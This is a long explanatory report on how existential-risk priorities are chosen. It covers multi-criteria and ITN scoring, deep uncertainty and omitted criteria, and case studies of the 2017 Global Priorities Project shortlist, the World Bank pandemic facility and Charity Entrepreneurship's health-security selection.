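# Choosing priorities in existential-risk work: how the choice is made, what gets left out, and how to test the result

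## What has to be decided, and under what uncertainty

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence and extreme climate change. Researchers, foundations and some government offices work on reducing such risks, but they have many more possible projects than they have the money or staff to pursue. They set priorities by listing the options, comparing them, and picking a few to fund or study.

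### Existential risks and solution areas

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). It uses "existential" only for dangers that are global in scope and terminal in intensity. A brutal worldwide regime that fell after ten years would not qualify, since humanity could recover from it.

The term "existential catastrophe" covers more than extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several cases that would be about as bad as extinction even though people survive. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world, or climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. She also specifies "premature" extinction, because physics guarantees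 that humanity will end at some point.

The broader definition is also vaguer. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, compare three versions of it and object that none specifies how large the loss must be, how likely it must be to be permanent, or how probable the event must be before it counts. They also find contested values in the definition. For example, Bostrom's later typology treats failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of fair and sustainable living without major technological progress would count as one. These objections matter most for borderline cases, since an asteroid that kills everyone would count under any threshold.

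Funders pay for work to reduce risks. A solution area is a group of related actions that somebody could fund or study together, such as pandemic planning or AI alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). One solution area can address several risks, and one risk can need several solution areas. Emergency food supplies would help after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid strike, while work on pandemics alone could include vaccine research, laboratory safety and disease surveillance. Some priority-setting exercises compare risks, some compare solution areas, and some compare single interventions. This report calls each item being compared a "candidate".

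### Why anyone wants a short list

The most obvious reason to set priorities is that resources are scarce. Aird's *Crucial questions for longtermists* starts from the observation that attention, talent and funding could go to many different risks, strategies and organisations. (Longtermists are people who give great moral weight to the far future.) It collects open questions about AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology, nuclear weapons, climate change and totalitarianism, and most of these topics split into many further questions. A foundation cannot hire experts in all of them. A research group with a dozen staff would end up with one person on each topic, and government ministers can give only limited attention to disasters that may never happen.

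Funders already divide their money this way. Cremer and Kemp found that by December 2021 the large foundation Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks.

Analysis costs money too. Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria at once. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a 2024 supplement to the Green Book, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, warns that the method can take a lot of time and resources, and that every added criterion means more work. Rating forty candidates on eight criteria takes 320 scores, and a ninth criterion adds forty more. Six candidates rated on eight criteria need only 48. Under British rules, officials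 may use multi-criteria analysis to cut a long list, but must then apply cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis to the shortlist. This saves work, but the candidates they drop early are also the ones they have examined least.

### The stages of the exercise

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) divides the work into four blocks: structure the problem, establish the options and how they perform, elicit the decision-makers' preferences, and review the output. Exercises on existential risk are often less formal, but they involve the same kinds of decision. It helps to split these decisions into six stages.

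1. Drawing the boundary. The analysts settle what question they are answering, for whom and over what period. Extinction only, or permanent tyranny as well? The next ten years or the next hundred?
2. Listing candidates. They write down the risks, interventions or solution areas that they will compare.
3. Choosing criteria. They pick the properties that will count, for example importance, tractability and neglectedness in the widely used ITN framework.
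4. Scoring. They give each candidate a value on each criterion, from data where data exist and from expert judgement where they do not.
5. Combining scores. They turn several scores into one overall judgement, often by weighting and adding them.
6. Selecting a set. They choose what to support. The Government Analysis Function tells the people who commission an analysis to be clear whether they want one winner or a portfolio, meaning several options together, because a portfolio raises considerations that a single choice does not.

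The stages don't always happen in this order. Options sometimes exist before the analysis begins and sometimes emerge from it, and a surprising result can lead people to revisit the criteria. Within any one pass, however, each stage works only with what earlier stages have supplied, so if the boundary excludes a risk, nobody lists or scores it.

### Numbers, causes and values

An analyst scoring work on preventing nuclear war faces three kinds of uncertainty. She is uncertain about a number, because she needs the probability of such a war this century and can only guess at it. She is uncertain about the causal model (what leads to what), because she doesn't know whether soot from burning cities would ruin harvests worldwide or whether the survivors would rebuild. She is also uncertain about values, which measurement can't resolve, because she has to judge how bad it would be if billions died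 and humanity recovered, compared with extinction.

All of this falls under deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses the term for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right conceptual model, the probability distributions for its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Any one of the three is enough. The current definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* has the same three parts. Both definitions include disagreement as well as ignorance. If five experts are each quite sure of a different model, the funder still faces deep uncertainty.

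Existential risk has all three parts. On numbers, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with AI as the largest contributor. Cremer and Kemp trace his figure for AI to a survey of machine learning researchers and doubt that the survey is reliable enough to support it. They may be right, but much better sources for such a number are hard to find.

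Cremer and Kemp regard it as an open question whether any single global catastrophe could permanently change humanity's course. They point out that economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead. If they are right, nobody has the causal model needed to tell which catastrophes humanity would recover from, and many priority rankings depend on that judgment.

People with different values disagree even about how bad extinction would be. Greaves notes that if the goodness of an outcome is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, extinction is enormously bad because it prevents all later lives. This conclusion is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which roughly judge an outcome by what it does to particular people. Views that put preventing suffering far ahead of creating happiness are less likely to support that conclusion, and some writers think humanity's early end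 would be a gain because of the harm people do to other animals. Someone with a suffering-focused view could reasonably give preventing permanent totalitarianism priority over preventing extinction, even if they accept every probability behind a colleague's opposite ranking.

### Almost no feedback

Plans for coasts, energy and transport also face deep uncertainty, but people setting priorities in existential-risk work can learn far less from results. A road-safety agency that ranks its junctions badly finds out within a few years, because crashes continue at the junctions it neglected. Bostrom points out that people learned to manage familiar dangers, from poisonous foods to epidemics, through repeated trial and error. The catastrophe that would test a ranking of existential risks has not happened, and if it were extinction, nobody would be left to revise the ranking.

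The absence of an existential catastrophe so far is weak evidence about how likely one is. Suppose one analyst puts a risk at 0.1% per century and another at 1%, a tenfold disagreement that could easily move the area from the bottom of a priority list to the top. If a century passes without the catastrophe, that outcome favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.009, because the first analyst gave it a probability of 99.9% and the second 99%. At that rate, it would take about 25,000 years without the catastrophe to favour the lower estimate ten to one.

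The historical record is also biased. The Alignment Forum's *existential risk* entry points out that people can only ever look back on a past without an existential catastrophe, however high the risk was. The argument is strongest for extinction, since the survivors of a permanent collapse could observe it. History is still useful because analysts can learn about parts of the causal chain from ordinary epidemics and nuclear near misses, but they cannot use these events to count how often the whole chain ends in existential catastrophe.

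A catastrophe that left survivors might not settle the matter either. Greaves imagines a totalitarian takeover that seems permanent. Someone writing soon afterwards could not be certain it was permanent, and so could not yet say whether it was an existential catastrophe. Because events will not reveal mistakes in time, analysts have to check the prioritization itself, for instance by changing doubtful numbers to see whether the same areas still rank highest.

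### Omissions and error bars

In the cases so far, the analysts know what they are unsure about. An omitted dimension is something relevant to the choice that the analysis leaves out entirely. Lempert and colleagues expect such omissions in long-range work, because factors very different from today's, and hard to imagine now, may come to dominate the future. Omitted dimensions come in four kinds.

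- An omitted candidate is a risk, intervention or solution area that never reached the list. Somebody listing threats to humanity in 1930 would hardly have written down nuclear weapons.
- An omitted criterion is a property that ought to affect the choice but on which nobody scored the candidates. A funder might score research areas on the size of the problem and the ease of progress, and never ask whether the research could itself do harm.
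- An omitted causal path is a way for one thing to bring about another that is absent from the model. If analysts count only deaths from heat, floods and failed harvests, they miss any effect of climate change on the chance of war between nuclear powers.
- An omitted affected group consists of people, or other beings, who bear the consequences without anyone counting them. A plan for feeding people after a nuclear war might score well on survival in the country that pays for it, with no figure for anywhere else.

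Aird's list includes questions about several of these gaps, such as how much climate change raises other existential risks, what harm risk-reduction work might do, and how likely it is that important risks have gone unnoticed.

When a writer leaves out a hazard on purpose and says why, readers have a stated judgment to dispute, which they lack when a hazard is simply overlooked. Bostrom names supervolcanoes, solar flares and gradual loss of fertility among the hazards he dropped from his list of extinction scenarios, and explains that they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster.

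Nor is there a number to doubt. Analysts usually express doubt about a score as an error bar, a range within which they think the true value lies. In the common weighted-sum method, the total for candidate *i* is

*V*ᵢ = *w*₁*s*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*s*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ᵢₙ

where *s*ᵢⱼ is its score on criterion *j*, *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to one. Analysts can put a range on every *s* and every *w* in the formula. They cannot put one on a term that they never wrote.

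In an invented example, area A scores 70 and area B scores 60, each give or take 4 points. The ranges, 66 to 74 and 56 to 64, do not overlap, so A's lead looks safe. Then a newcomer points out a criterion that everyone had missed. The group agrees to give it a fifth of the total weight, and scores A at 20 on it and B at 80. With the old criteria scaled down to make room, A now gets 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60, and B gets 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64. The original error bars did not account for this reversal, because the group had in effect given the missing criterion a weight of zero, with no uncertainty. Better data on the old criteria would have narrowed the error bars and made everyone more confident in A.

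Error bars also fail to capture the other omissions. A candidate left out of the comparison has no score, so it has no error bar. If a causal path or affected group is left out, the candidate's score still looks complete. For example, the range for climate change may cover all the uncertainty about heat deaths but leave out the wars that climate change could cause.

Leaving out a criterion doesn't always lead to a worse choice. In the example, B overtakes A only if it beats A by more than 40 points on the missing criterion. If the two areas score about the same on it, the group loses nothing by leaving it out. But the group can't check this for a criterion it hasn't thought of.

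One partial remedy is to add a residual category, a single entry covering every danger not on the list. Bostrom included "Something unforeseen" among his extinction scenarios, which he ordered roughly by probability, and placed it above natural disease and asteroid impact. Such an entry replaces an omission with an uncertain estimate, but it gives a funder much less to act on than a named danger does, because one can guess how likely an unlisted danger is without knowing what work would prevent it.

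## How a long list of proposals is cut to a few

The stages are easiest to follow when analysts record what they rejected, as in *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017). Farquhar, Halstead, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote the report for the Global Priorities Project, with money from Finland's foreign ministry, to tell diplomats, governments and international bodies which steps would do most to reduce existential risk. The appendix shows how they cut 107 proposals to 17, then six, then three.

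### From 107 proposals to three

The proposals came from the authors' brainstorming, a workshop at the Oxford Martin School in February 2016, and a working session that June between Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The organisers asked participants to be creative and not worry yet about reliability. To check for gaps, they also sorted interventions by whether they prevent a disaster, help people respond, help them endure the aftermath, or help survivors rebuild. Other groupings separated interventions that address one risk from those that address many, and those that reduce risk directly from those that build the capacity to do so later.

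The first cut began with four grounds for exclusion. The team removed proposals that

- duplicated or closely resembled others,
- were too general to imply a clear course of action,
- were so specific that only one particular actor could pursue them, or
- had little relevance to the international community, for instance because they mattered mostly to one group of researchers.

Each team member then scored the remaining proposals independently and in random order, considering how hard each would be to implement, how much value it would create, and how many resources already went towards it. These are close to the three factors of the ITN framework. Independent scoring keeps a confident colleague from influencing everyone else's scores, and random order makes it less likely that a proposal does well because of its place on the list, but neither corrects a mistake that all the scorers share.

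The 15 proposals with the best combined scores went through. The team then added two that had narrowly missed, because no other proposals from their categories had made the list. This was sensible, since scorers who judge proposals one at a time can easily pick 15 that resemble each other, and adding two made the list only slightly longer.

At the second stage the team examined each proposal's mechanism, likely effect, timescale and path to implementation, along with the institutions involved and any similar projects. The appendix names 16 of the 17 proposals. Four advanced: planning for engineered pandemics, more research funding, a treaty on extreme climate change (which the team narrowed to the governance of geoengineering), and scanning scientific papers for "dual-use" content, meaning results that could also help someone do harm. Another four became parts of a broader proposal to build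 international attention to existential risk: a short course for diplomats, lobbying the UN, a UN centre for existential risk, and giving future generations weight in governments' cost-benefit decisions. A World Bank insurance scheme for pandemics first appears among the six finalists, and may be the proposal the appendix omits.

The team dropped the other eight, for quite different reasons:

| Proposal | Why the team dropped it |
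|---|---|
| Liability insurance for risky pathogen research | Plausible, but a matter for synthetic biologists, and a relevant US advisory process had just closed |
| International agreements on stockpiles | Fair distribution would be difficult, and cost-effectiveness was unclear |
| A catalogue of knowledge needed for recovery | Better as a standalone project, with some overlap with existing work |
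| Support for responsible whistleblowers | Hard to do responsibly on top of the existing system |
| A forecasting body for existential risk | A general existential-risk organisation could decide for itself how much to forecast |
| A prize for cheap pandemic surveillance | Existing funding was sufficient, so more might have little effect |
| Exercises in finding institutions' weaknesses | Hard to do responsibly with confidential information |
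| Research on how technology will change diplomacy | Absorbed into the research-funding proposal |

Most of these reasons concern fit, overlap or practical difficulty. Hardly any are findings that the proposal would do little about existential risk if carried out well. Farquhar and colleagues say of a sample of the discarded ideas that they had not analysed them enough to decide whether any was good or bad.

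For the last cut, the team consulted specialists in each subject. It dropped research funding after feedback at a workshop. By then the scanning proposal had become an agreement between publishers to respect each other's decisions not to publish dangerous results. The team dropped this too, because export controls might make it unnecessary and better screening before funding would reduce the need for it. It also reduced the World Bank scheme to a side note. That left three recommendations: governance of research into solar radiation management (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight), international scenario planning for severe engineered pandemics, and building international attention.

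A critic can dispute each of these later decisions because the reasons are given. The 90 proposals removed in the first cut are much harder to argue about, because the appendix doesn't list them or show how many were removed under each exclusion rule. Some were duplicates, so fewer than 90 distinct ideas were lost, but nobody outside the team can tell how many.

The authors think it "very likely" that other groups with a different perspective "might have generated a different set of ideas". Their brainstorming sessions had begun to produce overlapping suggestions, which may mean that the group was running out of new ones. We can infer much less from that overlap about what a different group would have suggested.

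### Why no shortlisted proposal was specific to AI

The same report lists artificial intelligence among the leading existential risks, alongside nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics and global totalitarianism. It cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and it describes how a superintelligent system could itself be an existential risk if it arrived before researchers had solved certain technical safety problems. Yet none of the named proposals on the shortlist is specific to AI.

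Nuclear war and totalitarianism have no proposals of their own on the shortlist either, so the gap doesn't seem to reflect a blind spot about AI in particular. Pandemics and pathogen research account for most of the proposals aimed at a single hazard, and climate change has one. Many of the rest apply to several risks, and research funding, whistleblower support, a forecasting body or a UN centre could all have covered AI. Farquhar and colleagues also argue that building capacity often suits emerging or poorly understood risks, where nobody yet knows which specific steps to take, and AI in 2016 fitted that description fairly well.

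The diplomatic focus probably mattered too. Much of the AI safety work proposed at the time was technical research, which the rule against ideas relevant mainly to one research community could easily have excluded. But without the full list, we can't know whether AI proposals failed that rule, scored badly, or never came up in the workshops. Each would be a different fault in the process and need a different remedy, though there may have been no fault if the proposals were weak.

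The team's check for vanished categories might have missed the gap, because the three classifications the authors found most useful sort interventions by timing, breadth and directness, not by hazard. A shortlist could include prevention and recovery, narrow and broad proposals, direct work and capacity-building, and still have nothing on a hazard its own authors rank among the most serious.

So the shortlist is poor evidence that AI was a low priority in 2017, even for the team that wrote it. But a funder who used this list, drawn up for diplomats, as a general list of priorities would have missed AI-specific work altogether. The fit between AI and diplomacy has also changed since then. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) examines what informal diplomacy could do about catastrophic AI risk, which it describes as increasingly recognised in political and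 policy debates even though formal diplomatic processes remain slow and fragmented. A team repeating the 2017 exercise for the same audience today would probably include an AI proposal in its shortlist.

### What became of the World Bank facility

Events have since tested one of the six finalists, which is rare for proposals on such lists. The World Bank announced its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in May 2016, after the slow response to Ebola in West Africa. The plan combined $500 million of insurance, which would pay poor countries once an outbreak passed set thresholds, with $50–100 million in cash for more flexible use. Donor countries would pay the premiums, and part of the cover would come from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if the disaster happens.

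Farquhar and colleagues saw only an indirect link between the facility and existential risk. It could help with an engineered pandemic if its thresholds were broad enough, and it could push countries to improve their health systems if the insurance terms rewarded improvement. They also thought the sums were small compared with the $7 billion cost of responding to and recovering from Ebola. They recommended more money, either for the facility or for a rapid-access fund at the World Health Organization.

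The final terms met neither condition well. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the insurance covered a fixed list of viruses, including new influenza viruses, coronaviruses and the Ebola family. The list did not include an altered smallpox virus, which the 2017 report gives as an example of what laboratories had shown to be feasible. Countries could use the money to respond to an outbreak but not to prepare for one, and a country bordering an outbreak received nothing until the disease reached it.

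For a coronavirus, the insurance required, among other things, that 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, that 250 people had died in countries eligible for World Bank lending, and that cases there were growing exponentially. In mid-April 2020, an independent calculation agent confirmed that Covid-19 met every condition. Later that month, the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, or about $3 million each, and all of it had reached them by the end of September. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, and the whole facility closed on 30 April 2021.

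Most outside assessments are harsh. *The devil's in the detail*, an appraisal of new ways to finance pandemic response, concludes that the facility did not meet its stated objective because the bonds paid nothing for the 2018 and 2019 Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo and paid too little, too late for Covid-19. *Consider inequality*, written early in the pandemic, reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have qualified for an insurance payment. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020) adds that investors had collected almost $100 million in interest by the end of February that year.

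In the facility's defence, donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and poor countries received nearly twice that. The cash part did pay $61.4 million towards the Congo outbreaks. The World Bank also notes that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported Covid-19 cases when the insurance was triggered, though reported cases depend heavily on testing. Clarke, in *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, regarded the facility as an experiment to improve on rather than discard.

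Pandemic insurance for poor countries sounds like a good idea, and the scheme's serious problems were in its details: the thresholds, the virus list and the rules on spending. A scorer who had only a short description of the scheme would have been unlikely to find them. The team that looked longer did worry about the thresholds, the incentives and the amount of money, and those worries proved justified. One case can't show how often a closer look helps, but it does show that an idea's early score may be a poor guide to the version that somebody eventually builds.

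### Charity Entrepreneurship's health-security list

Unlike the 2017 team, Charity Entrepreneurship recorded how long each cut to its list took. The organisation researches ideas for new charities, then recruits and trains people to found them. In 2022 it looked for ideas in health security, which it defined as anything that reduces the danger of acute public health events, including natural and engineered pandemics. In *Rigorously prioritizing the top health security (biosecurity) ideas* (2023), it said it believed this was the first systematic and published prioritisation of interventions against biological or existential risks, and it invited corrections. The 2017 report appears to be an earlier example.

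Charity Entrepreneurship's staff listed over 200 ideas and reworked them into 150. According to the organisation's progress tracker, two or three people then spent 5 to 15 minutes on each and chose 41 by intuition. Reviews of 30 to 60 minutes, with expert opinions and quick cost-effectiveness estimates, cut these to between 10 and 15. A separate list of about 40 technologies went through five-hour first reviews. The staff chose a shortlist of six from the two lists and recommended two.

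Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2021-2022* lists five criteria for the final choice, in order of priority. First, an idea should beat a benchmark by a good margin (for global health policy, five times the cost-effectiveness of leading charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation). Second, it should leave a new charity few ways to fail. Third, the chosen ideas should vary in type. Fourth, the evidence should be good and hold up under uncertainty. The fifth criterion is expected value. Farquhar and colleagues also sought variety when they brought back two proposals, but Charity Entrepreneurship makes it a criterion from the start.

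For health security, the staff also looked for ideas that would both help prevent global catastrophes and produce health benefits that a charity could measure within a few years, a combination they called a "sweet spot". Neither of their two recommendations fully achieved this, since one was stronger on preventing catastrophes and the other on measurable health benefits.

The first was to campaign for governments to pay for new antimicrobial drugs by subscription, so that developers earn money even when doctors hold the drugs in reserve. The main reason for it was near-term health. Charity Entrepreneurship's *CE announcing our 2023 charity ideas apply now* (2023) put the cost at $0.10 per year of healthy life saved, counting only the charity's spending, or $110 including the government's. The second was to promote academic guidelines against dangerous dual-use research, to help prevent catastrophic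 pandemics. The staff thought success could save a million lives in expectation over 50 years, "with extremely high uncertainty".

The team said it had "somewhat missed" the target and had probably aimed too far towards near-term health from the start. When a reader asked about the falling cost of gene synthesis, which might put biological weapons within reach of many more people, a staff member replied that the team had not looked into it and might have missed something. Another reader questioned how much a campaign could raise the chance of a US law on drug subscriptions passing, and the staff member called his own figure of 7.5 percentage points guesswork. That idea had been through every stage of the process, including the long report at the end, and the result still depended partly on guesswork.

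Only one of the two picks became a charity in the programme that followed. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Presenting 2023 incubated charities round 2* (2023) announced four new organisations, including ARMoR, which works on antimicrobial resistance and started with a grant of $155,000. None works on dual-use research. The announcement gives no reason, but Charity Entrepreneurship had warned that this idea, more than most, needed founders with a rare professional background. The search began partly as a response to global catastrophic risks, but the charity it produced in that round is justified mainly by ordinary health benefits.

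### Which cuts rest on the least work

In both exercises the number of candidates falls fastest when the analysts know least about them.

| Cut | Candidates | Share removed | Work behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, first | 107 to 17 | 84% | Four exclusion rules, then individual scores on three properties |
| Second | 17 to 6 | 65%, partly by merging | Detailed look at each proposal |
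| Third | 6 to 3 | 50% | Deeper analysis with subject specialists |
| Charity Entrepreneurship, first | 150 to 41 | 73% | Two or three people, 5–15 minutes per idea |
| Second | 41 to 10–15 | 63–76% | Reviews of 30–60 minutes, expert opinion, quick estimates |
| Last | 6 to 2 | 67% | Long research reports |

In Charity Entrepreneurship's standard process, quick prioritisation takes about 190 hours for 200 to 350 ideas, or less than an hour each. The final reports take 700 to 900 hours for five to ten ideas, or at least 70 hours each. Exclusion rules can take even less time than quick prioritisation, because a reader can often apply one after seeing just a proposal's title.

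The easiest way to cut proposals is to narrow the search before making the list. Charity Entrepreneurship's staff tended to distrust risk estimates that rest on speculation about future technologies, and they preferred work with measurable results. They chose health security partly because epidemics have clear historical precedents. That choice is defensible for an organisation that starts small charities, but it excluded ideas about AI or nuclear war from the start.

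Quick cuts are still reasonable, because spending seventy hours on each of 150 ideas would take 10,500 hours, at least six times as long as the whole standard process. A simple model gives a rough idea of how often a quick cut loses something valuable. If the true merits of 150 ideas follow a bell curve and quick ratings correlate with true merit at 0.7, the best idea has about a 95% chance of surviving a cut to 41. With a correlation of 0.5 the chance is about 80%, and with 0.3 it is below 60%. Real correlations are hard to measure because ideas that fail the quick cut never get the long study that would reveal their merit.

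The model also assumes that rating errors are random. More raters would help with random errors, but not with errors that come from using the same measure. For quick prioritisation, Charity Entrepreneurship's staff mainly considered how many lives an idea would save over the next 50 years. They expected this to track the prevention of existential risks reasonably well, since the worst pandemics account for so much of the expected harm. But they noted that it made them keen on work on antimicrobial resistance and unenthusiastic about refuges, which are shelters meant to keep some people alive through a catastrophe. Someone concerned above all with extinction might well reverse that order.

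## How candidates are scored

The ITN framework scores candidates on importance, tractability and neglectedness. It defines these factors so that their product estimates how much good an extra dollar, or an extra year of one person's work, would do in an area.

### Three ratios whose units cancel

EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives the exact definitions:

- Importance = good done / share of the problem solved
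- Tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

"Share of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" each appear once on the top and once on the bottom, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. The good could be measured in deaths averted, years of healthy life or percentage points of extinction risk, as long as every area uses the same unit.

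Neglectedness can be calculated with simple arithmetic. If an area already receives $50 million a year, an extra dollar increases its funding by one fifty-millionth. The whole formula is true by definition. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that it holds however spending relates to progress, so it gives no information about future work until somebody estimates the factors.

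Holden Karnofsky first developed the framework as a set of questions around 2013, at the charity evaluator GiveWell. He did so for a project that later became Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient Giving (editor's note to Karnofsky 2012, *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*). GiveWell (2013) planned to spend about 20 hours on each of many causes, asking what the problem was, what people could do about it, and who else was working on it. It was looking for causes that received unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. In late 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out the version with ratios, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours later published. Toby Ord then applied the framework to existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020), treating a risk's importance as the amount it adds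 to total existential risk.

### A worked example and the boundary problem

According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis, but cancer research gets about 100 times as much money (over $80 billion a year, against $800 million). Suppose, in round numbers, that cancer kills 10 million people a year and tuberculosis 1.25 million, and that 1% more funding would solve 0.1% of either problem. The 0.1% is an invented figure.

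The last column adds an imaginary cancer that causes 5% of cancer deaths and gets 0.2% of the research money.

| | All cancer | Tuberculosis | One neglected cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 10 million | 1.25 million | 500,000 |
| Research funding a year | $80 billion | $800 million | $160 million |
| Importance: yearly deaths averted per 1% solved | 100,000 | 12,500 | 5,000 |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more funding | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
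| Neglectedness: % increase per extra $1 million | 0.00125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Yearly deaths averted per extra $1 million | 12.5 | 156 | 312.5 |

Tuberculosis scores more than twelve times as high as cancer as a whole, but the neglected cancer scores twice as high as tuberculosis. Narrowing the area from all cancer to that one cancer reduced importance by a factor of 20 but raised neglectedness by a factor of 500.

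Both cancer scores are correct. The 12.5 is what an extra million would achieve if spread across cancer research in the existing proportions, and the 312.5 is what it would achieve if it all went to the neglected part. A funder who can choose individual grants should care about the second number. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that well-chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health, and that a motivated person could make a problem look better or worse by redefining it.

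Using one boundary for importance and another for neglectedness is a mistake. For example, combining deaths from all cancers with funding for only the neglected one would give an estimate of 6,250 deaths averted per million dollars, which is 20 times too high. This mistake is easy to make because figures for the size of a problem usually cover the broad area, while lists of organisations "working on it" often include only specialised ones.

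Narrow areas also benefit from work outside them. Suppose general cancer research is worth as much to the neglected cancer as another $640 million of dedicated funding. Then a 1% increase in the dedicated budget raises total effective effort by only 0.2%, tractability falls to 0.02, and the neglected cancer's score drops from 312.5 to 62.5, well below tuberculosis. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness, and accounts for indirect effort by lowering tractability in this way. Without this adjustment, narrow areas that benefit from outside work score too high.

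### Is climate change neglected?

The long dispute over climate change as an existential-risk priority is largely about how broadly to define the problem. One side points out that governments and companies already spend far more than $100 billion a year on clean energy and other ways to cut emissions, which is enough to give climate change the lowest neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' scale. The other side replies that very little of this money goes towards understanding or preparing for the extreme outcomes that matter for existential risk, such as warming far above the central forecasts.

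If work on extreme warming received $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would score 8 on the same scale instead of 0, making it ten thousand times more neglected. But extreme warming is only part of the climate problem, so its importance needs a separate estimate. Cutting emissions also makes extreme warming less likely, which means that much of the spending on ordinary climate policy indirectly addresses it.

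How much the indirect effort matters depends on the work being scored. A funder considering another wind farm has little reason to treat extreme warming as a separate, neglected problem. But spending on wind farms is much less of a substitute for research on how several harvests might fail at once, or on how to govern attempts to cool the planet. Farquhar and colleagues in effect drew this boundary in 2017, when they narrowed a treaty on extreme climate change to the governance of geoengineering. A funder could accept that climate change as a whole is crowded and still rank one of these narrower areas near the top.

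GiveWell's definition of a cause suggests a less arbitrary way to draw boundaries. Problems belong to the same cause when the people working on them are likely to interact and when judging their work takes overlapping knowledge. By this test, emissions policy and emergency food supplies look like separate causes, even though both relate to global warming. The test is loose, but it makes it harder to draw a boundary just to win an argument.

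### Why neglectedness counts at all

Current spending affects how much the next dollar achieves only if returns diminish. The usual reason to expect diminishing returns is that people take the best opportunities first. In the simplest model, progress grows with the logarithm of resources. If the share of the problem solved is *k* ln *R*, where *R* is total resources, an extra dollar adds *k*/*R*. The tractability is *k* and the neglectedness is 1/*R*. Under this model, going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

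Cotton-Barratt derived the same form in a different way, in an essay on problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose people have already spent *z* on a problem, and you think there is a probability *p* of solving it by the time spending reaches *y*. If equal percentage increases in spending between *z* and *y* are equally likely to produce the solution, the next dollar has a chance of about *p* / (*z* ln(*y*/*z*)) of solving the problem. Multiplying that by *B*, the benefit of having the answer a year sooner, gives *kB*/*z*, where *k* = *p*/ln(*y*/*z*). *B* is the scale of the problem, 1/*z* its neglectedness and *k* its tractability.

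Cotton-Barratt's test case was nuclear fusion. He assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time spending reaches 100 times its current level, which gives about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. The difficulty estimate is a guess, but it enters the formula only through a logarithm. If a 50% chance of success required 1,000 times current spending instead of 100, the benefit would fall from $22 to about $14. He therefore thinks tractability may matter less than the other factors when a problem is plausibly soluble, though it can still rule out impossible projects such as a perpetual motion machine.

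Some evidence supports logarithmic returns. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially, as the theory predicts, though he accepts that other causes may contribute. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's work on the number of first-rate contributors to scientific fields, which fits a logarithm in mature fields but a square root in young ones. A field with a hundredth of the money has a hundredfold advantage if returns are logarithmic, but only a tenfold advantage if they follow a square root. Many fields in existential-risk work are young, so the usual scores may exaggerate the advantage of working on neglected ones. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight with too little justification, which seems a reasonable criticism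 for young fields.

The logarithmic assumption also leads to a rule for dividing money. *The Precipice* recommends giving each risk resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk when the risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which are more tractable. If returns are logarithmic and *k* is the same for every risk, the last dollar does the same good everywhere exactly when spending is proportional to importance. But *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, points out that the chapter has no method for measuring tractability, and asks whether returns on existential-risk work diminish.

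Returns to extra spending sometimes don't diminish. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* uses a simple model in which a problem stays unsolved until spending reaches a threshold, and is then solved completely. If everyone knows that a vaccine needs $100 million and donors have given $99 million, the last million is worth far more than the first. A small donor who followed the neglectedness score would instead choose an untouched project that their money cannot finish. When nobody knows the threshold, averaging over many possible thresholds smooths the returns, and a logarithmic curve is again a fair approximation.

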